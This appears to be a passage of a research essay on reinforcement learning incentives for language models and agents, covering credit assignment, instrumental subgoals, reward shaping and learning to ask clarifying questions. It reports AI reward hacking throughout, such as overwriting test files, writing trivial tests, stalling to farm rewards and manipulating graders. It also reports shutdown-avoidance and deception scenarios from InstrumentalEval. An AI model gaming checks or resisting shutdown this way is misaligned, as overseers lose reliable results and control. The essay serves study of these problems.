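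*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves an exact version of this for a single group. Suppose two of four pancake recipes begin with the same line, "multiply every quantity by 1.5". One of those two is correct, and the other three recipes in the group are wrong. The shared line receives +1.73 from the correct recipe and −0.58 from the other recipe that begins with it, a total of +1.15. The total is the same if the line gets its own reward, the average reward of the recipes that begin with it (0.5), and the line's advantage in each of those recipes is computed from that reward. The theorem states that this equality holds for every shared opening in every group, assuming that the loss is divided by the batch's total length and that each batch is used for one update.

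When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six, 99.8% of the groups had overlapping openings of this kind. Even a single-token overlap counts, so that percentage overstates how much of the text received credit of its own. But they found that the overlapping share grew considerably during training.

The implied reward depends on how the current policy continues an opening. If the policy usually continues a promising opening badly, GRPO can make that opening less likely even when it led to the best response in the group. "Useful" here means useful to the current policy, and the formal study of thinking depends on this point.

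### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why training would favour an action that earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent. Their *thought MDP* extends an ordinary MDP with a set of thought states Z, a set of thought actions 𝒞 and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. The policy selects either an ordinary action or a thought action based on the environment state s and the thought state z. Ordinary actions affect only s and may earn a reward, while thought actions change only z and earn no reward.

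In a language model, the environment state is the question plus the part of the response that counts towards the score. The thought state is everything else the model has written. For example, DeepSeek-R1 puts its reasoning between special markers, and the verifier ignores it. Whether a token is a thought therefore depends on where it appears, not on what it means.

The analysis assumes that thought transitions are deterministic, as they are when a model appends a token. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent could keep thinking just to put off a penalty. Finally, it assumes that the agent can reach a positive reward from every state, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking. Hanna and Corrado discount thinking steps like other steps, and assume that the environment waits while the agent thinks.

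Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose it took k of them in state s before acting. They would earn no reward and leave s unchanged, so the value at the start would be γᵏ times the value at the moment of acting. A policy that skipped the thought actions and otherwise acted the same way would have a higher value, so the original policy was not optimal.

The last step needs γ to be less than 1. Developers of language models usually set γ = 1, as does the analysis in *TPPO*, so delay doesn't reduce the return. A policy that thinks can then be optimal, though some policy that doesn't think will do at least as well. The proof also allows the policy to be any function. A language model that followed the proof's optimal policy would have to answer an olympiad problem without any working. Since a real network does a limited amount of computation per token,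 it may be unable to represent such a policy, let alone learn it.

Thinking can nevertheless be an improvement on the policy the agent has now. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a textbook procedure that works out the values of the current policy and then switches every state to the action with the highest Q-value. For an ordinary action a and a thought action c, these are

Q(s, z, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′, z)]

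Q(s, z, c) = γV(s, z′)

Suppose the current policy acts without thinking in (s, z), and the improved policy takes thought c there. Then γV(s, z′) must be greater than the Q-value of every ordinary action. The current policy's action is one of these, and its Q-value is V(s, z), so V(s, z′) > V(s, z).

The improvement step picks a thought only if the existing policy does better after it. With γ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of success without thinking, the thought has to raise the chance above about 56% to make up for the delay. Hanna and Corrado describe the policy as a set of sub-policies, one for each thought state, and a thought as a switch from one to another. If all the sub-policies are equally good, thinking has no benefit.

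They illustrate this with an agent in a row of ten squares that has two thought states. In the first it initially walks away from the goal, and in the second towards it. After one round of policy iteration, the agent has learned to switch to the second thought state before walking. After four rounds, it no longer does this near the goal. After ten, its policy in the first thought state has improved enough that it walks straight to the goal from any square without switching.

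An agent that learns from samples also has to come across the useful thought. Hanna and Corrado show that a thought can make a goal easier to find if the probability of having the thought, multiplied by the chance of success after it, is greater than the chance of success without it. This agrees with Clay and colleagues' finding about the film quotation, that sparse rewards could only strengthen behaviour the model already produced occasionally.

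To see whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the "thinking" version, the prompt also contained the running totals, up to 20018 + 6850. Accuracy rose from 5.06% to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 48.8% for Llama-2-7b, and every other model improved too. But the researchers supplied the totals, all correct, so the model had only one addition left to do. The test shows that these models can use correct intermediate results, but not that they would write them unprompted. The researchers did not go on to train the models with reinforcement learning.

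They ran that training on a small network in a five-by-five grid. The network first learned to imitate an agent that announced "A" before walking to the bottom right corner and "B" before walking to the top left. The announcements had no effect on the grid. A new task, "C", then rewarded the network only after it had visited both corners in order. The pretrained network learned the task much faster when it could still output the letters. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. Networks without the pretraining never learned the task.

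A pretrained network that could not use the letters still began to learn, but far more slowly. To the researchers' surprise, a few consecutive downward moves could also make it head for the bottom right corner, so physical moves can serve as thoughts too.

### Which subgoals a single response can have

The objection is therefore partly right. Writing down a running total, splitting a problem into cases, recalling a relevant theorem or checking a result can be worthwhile purely because it makes the correct answer more likely. More computation can also be a subgoal, since longer working gives the model more steps before it has to commit to an answer. These fully meet the definition of instrumental subgoals, but the condition they bring about is a condition of the model's own text.

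Compare the repair task with only one turn, in which the model has to name a fix. It can reason at length about what the prompt implies, and this may help if the prompt contains clues. If w stands for the hidden facts, the best expected reward for a prompt x is

max over y of Σ_w Pr(w | x) r(x, y, w)

While writing its response, the model can neither change w nor learn anything that changes Pr(w | x). The two faults are equally likely, and a fraction q of tasks need write access, which the model cannot request, so it can succeed at most (1−q)/2 of the time, however long it thinks. It cannot read the log or obtain access, and for the same reason it cannot collect passwords or save notes for later. The only resource it can manage is its tokens, which it can use sparingly, but it cannot raise the limit.

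### Running code and persuading a grader

The formula assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the prompt, the response and facts the response cannot alter. Two common kinds of scoring may not fit this assumption, and *Olmo 3* uses both. About 23,000 of the 105,000 prompts for its reasoning models are coding problems, for which the verifier runs the response against test cases. Another 21,000 are chat prompts, for which a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer.

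Running code usually makes no difference. The program starts in a clean environment, the verifier compares its output with the expected output, and a later program finds nothing left over. The model sees none of this before its response ends, so the whole test is just a way of computing r(x, y). But suppose the program can overwrite the file that contains the tests. Doing so changes something outside the text, and is worthwhile only because the verifier reads that file afterwards. This is an instrumental subgoal with external state, in an episode with a single response. (One response can also contain a whole program of steps, which the next section takes up.)

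If a change made by one response lasts into the next episode, the problem is no longer a bandit, because that response affects the conditions for later ones. Yet the policy gradient credits a response only with the reward from its own episode. If a leftover file helps later responses, they receive the credit, and training has no direct way to reinforce the response that left the file.

A grader that reads the response is a harder case. Suppose a response opens by claiming that the writer has verified every step, and the grader then reads the rest less critically. The claim is worth making for its effect on the grader. If the grader is a frozen model that scores each response from scratch, the score is still a fixed function of the text and the bandit formula holds. We could equally say that the reward function gives higher scores to responses with such claims, or that the response has changed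 the grader's assessment, which lies outside the text. The second description is more natural for a human rater, whose beliefs are part of the external state and may persist when they read the next response.

So single-response training leaves room for subgoals outside the text, but only ones that involve whatever computes the reward. These subgoals remain possible when an episode is limited to one turn, though isolating the tests from the program removes the one about the test file.

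### InstrumentalEval and the OLMo 3 checkpoints

If single-response training on verifiable tasks does not reward avoiding shutdown or gaining access to systems, it should not push a model steadily towards such behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined a related question using a benchmark from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., February 2025), which asked whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Two finished models can differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning, so Alparslan and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 training checkpoints.

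The benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that some prominent sceptics may disrupt. It has to describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice at once. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested. The table gives the percentage of answers that did, at some of the checkpoints.

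| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning started, during preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The peak at step 200 was only six answers higher than the count after preference tuning, and at step 175 the rate was just 34.2%. The later fall is much clearer, from 29 answers after preference tuning to 9 at the end.

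The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less secure. Between that stage and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. The p-values for two tests of the change in scores are 0.015 and 0.03 in the paper's abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in its main text, so some must be wrong, though all four are below 0.05. In the larger 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, again with overlapping intervals.

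The judging adds more uncertainty. A second judge agreed with the first on 68.75% of answers on average, but on only 55.3% at step 200, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Agreement on the final model was 88.2%. UK Government BEIS's *InstrumentalEval*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, rated GPT-4o as strategically appearing aligned in 36.4% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 63.6% using the original code.

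Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. According to *Olmo 3*, the reasoning models' responses during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Many answers may therefore have ended before the model finished reasoning, and a change in how the model begins its reasoning could have affected the score.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because a verifier for mathematics or code gives little incentive for broad instrumental strategies, and that a constraint to stay near a reference model may have helped. The first suggestion agrees with the bandit analysis, but a missing incentive would explain only why the rate did not rise, and the rate fell by more than two thirds. The second does not fit the reinforcement learning stage, because *Olmo 3* dropped the KL penalty there. Another possibility is a general shift towards more acceptable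 answers, since the model's average on a separate set of safety tests rose modestly over the same period, from 67.7 to 70.7.

A score on InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes about a fictional situation. The model has no system to hack and no copy of itself to start, so the benchmark can't show that it pursues a goal, unlike tests in which agents have real tools and sometimes misbehave. The wording of the prompt also strongly affects the score. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the same 76 scenarios. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 81.69% when the instruction encouraged it to preserve its ability to act, and 2.82% when the instruction required transparency and compliance. That gap is more than twice the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring OLMo checkpoints. Hoscilowicz therefore treats the scores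 as labels for outputs and draws no conclusion about intent. Alparslan and colleagues similarly caution that the final model may reason less about deceiving people, or may only have become less likely to put such reasoning into words.

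## What does external state add that can make a subgoal worthwhile?

Suppose the prompt in the repair task names the fault, so the agent knows which fix to apply, but in a fraction q of tasks the fix works only with write access. An agent that can only name a fix succeeds with probability 1 − q, however well it reasons, while an agent that can request access first can succeed every time.

### Immediate reward and later value

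A standard identity in reinforcement learning does this:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

The term r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γE[V(s′)] is the discounted expected value of the state after the action, which we call "later value". With hidden state, the history replaces s. A request for access has an immediate reward of −0.1, so any reason to make it must come from later value.

Almost any action that doesn't end the episode leaves some later value, though. An agent that wasted a turn could still apply the fix afterwards. We can therefore define the *instrumental value* of an action as the later value it adds, compared with a turn that costs nothing and changes nothing:

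I(s, a) = γ( E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | no change] )

If the episode ends after one step, no reward can follow and both values are zero. If γ = 0, the bracketed term is multiplied by zero. Either way, the instrumental value is zero and only the immediate reward matters.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method and tried it on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each episode, the model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. The tests earned a separate reward for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the program's reward, and the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that a bad program could pass. MONA gave each step only its own reward. With MONA, the model wrote better programs, as judged by a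 separate set of high-quality tests, even though its measured reward was lower. Both versions of the model tried the simple-test strategy during training, so the difference was in what training reinforced.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how common it is. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that detects which test is running and returns the expected answer.

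### Three conditions

Write access is useful because the permission lasts beyond the turn in which the agent obtains it, the agent can then apply a fix that needs it, and the reward depends on that fix. In general, there are three conditions for acquiring something to be worthwhile as a means:

- the action changes something that lasts;
- a later decision can use the change;
- reward depends on that decision.

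Access would fail the first condition if it expired immediately, the second if it arrived on the last turn, and the third if it were to a service that nobody had asked the agent to repair.

The formula for instrumental value is slightly broader than these conditions because it counts delayed rewards as well as resources for later use. If a fix took an hour to work and the reward came then, the formula would count that reward as later value, even though the agent had nothing left to decide.

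None of the three conditions requires external state. A running total in a single response meets them all: it stays in the text, later tokens use it, and the score depends on the answer. External state widens the range of changes that can last to include, for example, one that makes a service accept a fix it would otherwise reject, which text in the model's own context cannot do.

New information, such as what the agent learns from reading the log, helps only if it might lead the agent to choose a different fix. This condition doesn't apply to a new capability, such as write access, which helps even if the agent's choice of fix stays the same.

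### When write access is worth its cost

The later value is 1 with access, because the known fix always works, and 1 − q without it. The instrumental value of access is therefore q, and a request is worthwhile when q is greater than 0.1.

| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, fix at once | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Expected return, request access and then fix | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Instrumental value of access | 0.30 | 0.05 |
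| Net gain from requesting | +0.20 | −0.05 |

With q = 0.05, access still has instrumental value, but not enough to cover the cost of the request. If requests were free, an agent would have reason to make one even if it needed access in only one task in a thousand. Nothing in this reward represents the risk of giving an agent permissions it rarely needs. (The power-seeking theorems ask a broader question, how often such options are worth having across many reward functions.)

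### One response can be a whole plan

Suppose the agent can respond only once, but its response is a program that a computer runs against the service. The program can request access, wait until the service grants it and then apply the fix. If each operation carries the same penalty as before, the expected reward is 0.9, the same as with two turns. If the prompt doesn't name the fault, the program can read the log first and use it to choose the fix. The expected reward is then 0.8, the same as with three turns in the original task.

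So a single response can acquire a resource and use it, and can even gather information. Its instrumental value under the formula is still zero, because the whole program is one action and its 0.9 counts as immediate reward. If we treated each line of the program as an action, the line that requests access would again have an instrumental value of q. An instrumental value of zero may therefore mean only that the response acquires and uses the resource within the same action.

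Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward arrives or the environment gives a response that the policy could take into account. In this example, the replies go to the program, not the model, so the whole plan is one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very long or consequential single steps are hard to evaluate, and advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

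Extra turns help an agent handle unexpected replies. If the service requests a reason for access, a program that did not allow for the request will fail, while an agent with another turn can respond. But external state matters more than the number of turns, because turns alone are not enough to make a subgoal worthwhile. In an episode of ten unrelated arithmetic questions, each scored as soon as the model answers, no answer affects a later question or score, so every answer has zero instrumental value.

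### An incentive that training may miss

The three conditions are necessary for this kind of incentive, but they don't ensure that training will produce the behaviour. One reason is that V depends on what the agent currently does next. Suppose the agent knows the fault but applies the right fix only 60% of the time. Access then raises its chance of success from 0.6(1 − q) to 0.6, so the instrumental value of access is only 0.6q. With q = 0.15, that is 0.09, which is less than the penalty for making the request. Training would discourage requests even though the best policy makes them. By the time the agent had learned to apply the right fix reliably, it might have stopped making requests, leaving training with none to reinforce.

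A second problem is noise. *SLEA-RL* (2026), a method for training multi-turn agents, points out that the reward in many environments is zero until the last step, so the return from an early action is the discounted final reward. Training therefore needs many episodes to identify which actions contributed. In the repair task with q = 0.3, requesting access gains 0.2 on average, and it takes about five episodes without a request to reduce the sampling error in their average return to that size. With q = 0.11, the gain is only 0.01, and reducing the error to that size takes nearly a thousand episodes.

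*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) studied tasks with subgoals that are essential to success but earn no reward themselves. Even deep reinforcement learning algorithms designed around subgoals failed to exploit them, and learning depended heavily on how soon the reward followed the subgoal. A language model may start with an advantage on a subgoal such as requesting permissions, because it has read about people doing this and may sometimes do it before any reinforcement learning.

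### How much freedom the reward leaves

The repair task has only one resource to acquire, while a real server has many. A reward for the final result is the same however the agent reaches it. Some writers on AI alignment argue that how much instrumental behaviour an agent shows depends on how loosely the reward constrains the intermediate steps.

Next-token prediction is at one end of their scale. Training grades each prediction immediately against a fixed text, and the model can't change later tokens to make them easier to predict. An agent that receives its first reward after thousands of steps is at the other end. Almost everything it learns is an intermediate step, and training accepts any sequence of steps that earns the reward. For example, a developer training an agent on a real server could reward each command that matches an engineer's recorded session, or could check only whether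 the service responds at the end. With the second reward, the agent might copy an administrator's password or replace the service with a script that passes the check.

These writers add that undirected trial and error almost never reaches a very distant reward. Training that works in practice therefore relies on some guidance, such as a pretrained model, which narrows the range of strategies the training is likely to find.

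Critics reply that a guided system can still surprise people. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has enough structure to learn chess, but nobody reading its code could predict its strategies, only that it would probably win. Defenders of the argument accept this but answer that the game's structure limits where MuZero's search can go. That limit is less reassuring when an agent has access to real computer systems.

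Another objection is that a model trained only to predict text can still write the plans of a character who has goals. If someone connects the model to tools and asks it to imitate a team of ambitious engineers, it may pursue the team's subgoals. The defenders largely agree, and limit their claim to the predictor itself, before prompting or fine-tuning gives it a character to play. They also concede that the computation behind a single token has intermediate steps, which differ from external steps more in degree than in kind.

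The argument also tends to conflate the frequent reward in next-token prediction with the model's inability to influence later targets. An agent with frequent rewards may well be able to influence later rewards. Because rewards add up over the episode, the agent benefits from reaching states where it can collect more of them. Frequent rewards constrain an agent usefully only if they are given for the right things.

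### Rewarding the means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a reward function includes some of the value of a state as well as its true reward. Their example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1 and the *terminal goal* gives a large reward M. The agent can choose "stay" or "move". From the common state, a move reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. From the instrumental goal, a move always reaches the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The process never ends, and the agent aims to maximise its average reward per step.

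With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 over 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible.

Suppose a developer notices that every success passes through the instrumental goal and raises the reward there from −1 to 2. The full cycle now earns 22 over 17 steps, about 1.29 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 2 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to go there and stay, but this earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. The same happens with any reward above 1.25 for the instrumental goal, or above about 0.2 when ε = 1/100.

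Marklund and colleagues define the mixing of reward and value in general. A substitute reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with the optimal value function V\* if, up to shifting and scaling,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. (Because the process never ends, V\* measures how much more than the average the agent can expect to earn from each state.) In the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the instrumental goal has a value 16.8 higher than the common state, and the terminal goal's is 18.9 higher. The two goals have very different rewards but similar values. A β of about 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. Their main theorem states that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

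Developers can unintentionally cause conflation when they learn a reward from people's choices. Suppose people compare short pieces of behaviour and take into account where each piece is likely to lead, but the learning method assumes they judge only the reward within each piece. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. For longer pieces, it is a mixture of reward and value.

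Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. Completing the level would have ended the game and cut off any further reward. They also describe a hypothetical agent that people want to shut down. If the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown, the agent can collect more reward by staying on and repeating them.

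They suggest that the risk arises in environments where the agent can't reach the true goal often and can easily remain in a valuable intermediate state whose true reward is well below average. Their proofs that conflation leads to the worst possible policy cover only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to fit the definition of conflation only loosely.

### Paying for progress

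Agentic tasks often have both properties, because success ends the episode while many intermediate steps are repeatable. Suppose the developer of the repair agent adds a reward of 0.3 for every granted request, including repeated ones, so that each request earns 0.2 after its cost. Suppose also that each request has a 10% chance of timing out the episode. Once the agent has access, applying the fix earns 1 and ends the episode. Making requests until the episode times out takes ten turns on average and earns 0.2 per turn, for an average total of 2. The best policy under this reward therefore never applies the fix, and it averages −1 under the original reward. If the agent could observe how many turns remained, the best policy would be to make requests until the last turn and then apply the fix.

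*What Broke & Why* describes the same problem in web tasks, where a model that earns points for each field it fills in can learn to keep doing so without submitting the form. It recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if the model completes the task. The model then gains nothing by never finishing, but it can still add needless steps before it finishes.

Capping the bonus has a similar limitation. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a final reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and adds 0.1 for every turn with a valid tool call, up to a total bonus of 1. The cap is meant to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls. It ensures that a success always scores higher than a failure, but a success with ten calls still scores 2.0, compared with 1.1 for a success with one.

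A model can also learn to treat a means as an end when nothing outside the text changes. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on mathematics, using a second model to score each step of a solution. When training added up these scores, the model learned to write only preliminary thinking, which scored well, and never to solve the problem. *Stop Summation* then valued a solution by its lowest-scoring remaining step, so extra good steps no longer raised its value. This greatly reduced the behavior, although some models found other shortcuts, such as putting the whole response into a single step.

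*Potential-based shaping* is a way to reward progress without changing which policies are best. The developer gives each state a score Φ, the potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Let Φ be 0.3 when the repair agent has access and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode, and let γ = 1. The first request earns an extra 0.3, repeated requests earn nothing extra, and the end of the episode takes the 0.3 back. The additions come to zero whatever the agent does.

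Taking the bonus back is essential. With q = 0.05 and no bonus, fixing the service at once earns 0.95, while requesting access first earns 0.9. A one-off bonus that the agent could keep would raise the return for requesting access first to 1.2, giving the agent a reason to acquire access even though fixing the service at once is the better choice without the bonus.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model define a measure of progress for each part of a task and uses that measure as the potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also takes its potential from a language model's scores, and notes that these can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing which policies are optimal. Bad scores can still slow learning. Shaping also doesn't remove incentives already in the original reward, so with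 q = 0.3 the repair agent still has reason to request access.

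## When does it pay an agent to gather information first?

Unlike write access, information from the log can help the repair agent only by leading it to choose a better fix. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gives the classical account of what such information is worth.

### What an observation is worth

The *value of information* is the best expected reward with an observation minus the best expected reward without it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to questions that an assistant asks a user. In the notation used so far, their formula is

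VOI(a) = E_o[ max over y of E[R(y) | h, a, o] ] − max over y of E[R(y) | h]

Here h is the history, a is the question or lookup, o is the reply, and R(y) is the reward for a final action y. An agent that sees the reply before choosing y can pick a different action for each reply, instead of one action for all cases.

When q = 0 in the repair task, no fix needs write access, and the only unknown is which of two equally likely faults has occurred. An agent that acts at once succeeds half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. Reading the log first reduces the reward by 0.1, and the benefit depends on how often the log shows the right fault.

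| Accuracy of the log | Success after reading | Value of information | Return after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The break-even accuracy is 60%. (A log that is wrong 80% of the time is worth as much as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the agent knows this and does the opposite.)

Before subtracting any penalty for gathering it, the value of information is never negative for a single ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore the reply and act as planned. It is zero if no reply would change the choice. Suppose fault A causes 90% of outages and the log is 80% accurate. Even if the log names fault B, the probability of fault A only falls to 69%, so fixing A is still the better choice. The log changes the agent's belief but not its action, so reading it wastes 0.1.

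Gathering information can leave an agent worse off if other people know that it has looked and react to this. It can also hurt a real model, which, unlike an ideal agent, can misread what it finds or lose track of the task.

### Questions that lead to other questions

An observation that has no value by itself can still be the right first step. Suppose again that the two faults are equally likely, and that the agent has turns to spare and can reread the 80% log, with fresh errors each time. If the second reading agrees with the first, the agent keeps its choice. If it disagrees, the faults are equally likely again and switching gains nothing, so the success rate stays at 80%. But if the agent reads a third time whenever the first two readings disagree, the success rate rises to 89.6%. This plan takes 1.32 extra readings on average, which is worthwhile with a penalty of 0.05 per reading but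 not 0.1.

A guessing game shows this on a larger scale. Someone picks one of 157 equally likely words, and the player asks yes/no questions and gets truthful answers. (ArCHer trained dialogue agents on guessing games.) Each question can at best halve the list. Seven questions can distinguish only 2⁷ = 128 words, so a perfect player needs up to eight, and 7.4 on average.

If the player may ask only one question before guessing, "Is it an animal?" is no more useful than "Is it 'apple'?". The first might split the list nearly in half, while the second separates one word from the other 156. But either raises the chance of winning from 1/157 to 2/157, because the player can prepare one guess for "yes" and another for "no". The even split is better only if the player can ask more questions afterward.

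*Information gain* shows the difference immediately. It measures how much a reply is expected to reduce uncertainty, usually in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The even split gains about 1 bit of the 7.3 needed, and the question about "apple" gains 0.06. But information gain doesn't account for what the agent will do with the answer. When fault A causes 90% of outages, the 80% log provides about 0.1 bits but has no value for choosing a fix.

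### Why a single reply favours guessing

A model that has to finish in one response cannot ask any of these questions. In the guessing game, it can name one word and win once in 157 games, or list all 157 words if the rules allow it. In other tasks, it can also hedge or cover every case. For example, it could tell an engineer "if the log shows fault A, do this; if it shows fault B, do that", which leaves the engineer to gather the information. This works well with two cases, badly with hundreds, and not at all if the output has to be one booking or one picture.

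An agent with several turns may still not learn to gather information first if training scores each reply separately. In the repair task with a perfect log, reading the log earns −0.1 on that turn, while guessing a fix earns 0.5 on average. Training that credits each turn only with its own reward will therefore favour the guess, even though reading first leads to a return of 0.9. Similarly, a person comparing two replies to a request may prefer one that attempts an answer over one that only asks a question.

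M R and colleagues describe a remedy by Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi (2025), who simulated the next turns of the conversation and preferred the question that led to the best answers. Having raters give points to any question that looks useful would instead reward asking as an end in itself, rather than as a means to better answers.

### Learning to ask from the final reward

M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to ask about missing details in requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. A second model, which could see the full description, played the user. The assistant asked one question per hidden detail and then wrote its own description. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in that description, and the questions themselves earned no reward.

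Training raised the share of details recovered on 78 test images from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than better guesses.

A final reward can teach an assistant to ask useful questions because the values of successive questions add up. If a question's value is how much its answer raises the best expected reward, the total is the best expected reward after the last answer minus the best expected reward before the first question. The starting figure does not depend on the questions, so raising the final reward raises the total value of information, as long as the assistant uses the answers well.

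But the researchers fixed the number of questions during training, so the assistant learned what to ask and not when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

The simulated user was also unusually easy to question, since it knew every detail and answered patiently. The researchers therefore tested the assistant with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce photographs and could stop answering at any time. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained assistant's rounds had longer questions and answers but were shorter overall. The average improvement in the image's similarity to the photograph nearly doubled, from 0.0085 to 0.0160 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The participants had the photograph in front of them, so the experiment doesn't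 cover users who are still working out what they want.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that final reward did much less to teach a model when to ask. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. Some of the questions left out a necessary detail, such as the year. GPT-4o played a user who knew what the question meant, and the model could ask this user up to three times before answering. Its version before this training never asked in tests.

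The researchers added two terms to the reward for the final answer. The *information reward* depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The *ambiguity bonus* is +0.3 for asking a clarifying question when the query is ambiguous and −0.3 for not asking one. Asking about a clear query also lowers the reward by 0.3.

| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (F1) |
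|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With information payment | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

So most of the asking came from the separate rewards, probably because a model that almost never asks produces few successful questions for training to reinforce. The film quotation that a small model never learned is a similar case.

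The bonus also taught the model to ask unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, around 60% of the model's questions would go to users whose queries were already clear. The ambiguity bonus requires queries to be labeled as ambiguous or clear. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Paying for information directly

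Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded questions only for the information they produced. They added a small model, the clarifier, to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. After each tool call by the main agent, the clarifier could ask the simulated user a question or do nothing. Its reward was

log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history),

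averaged over the tokens of a written statement of what the user really wanted. Staying silent earned 0, so a useless question could be worse than none. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking for confirmation of the new size and colour earned −0.05. Asking how the customer wanted to pay brought out a gift card number and earned 0.65.

With the agent used for the main comparison, training reduced the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that a judge model rated highly, success in the main comparison fell to 13.2%, below the 15.4% without a clarifier.

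The agent had little to gain from gathering information in that comparison. It succeeded only 18.0% of the time when the user stated everything at the outset, and 17.8% of the time with the trained clarifier. Most of its failures must therefore have had causes other than missing information.

The simulated user mattered even more. In early experiments, it was so cooperative that it answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier learned to keep asking such questions, collecting a high reward without learning what it needed to know. Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter user who answered vague questions with "No, that's all." Computing their reward also requires the user's true goal, which is available in a simulation but not from a real customer.

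Other researchers measure information differently. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question if the answer contains information the assistant did not already have. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a turn by how much the reply changes the agent's next action. This is closer to the value of information because reading a log that cannot change the choice of fix would get no reward. But a reply can change the next action for the worse, so InfoPO combines this reward with one for completing the task.

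### When searches are free

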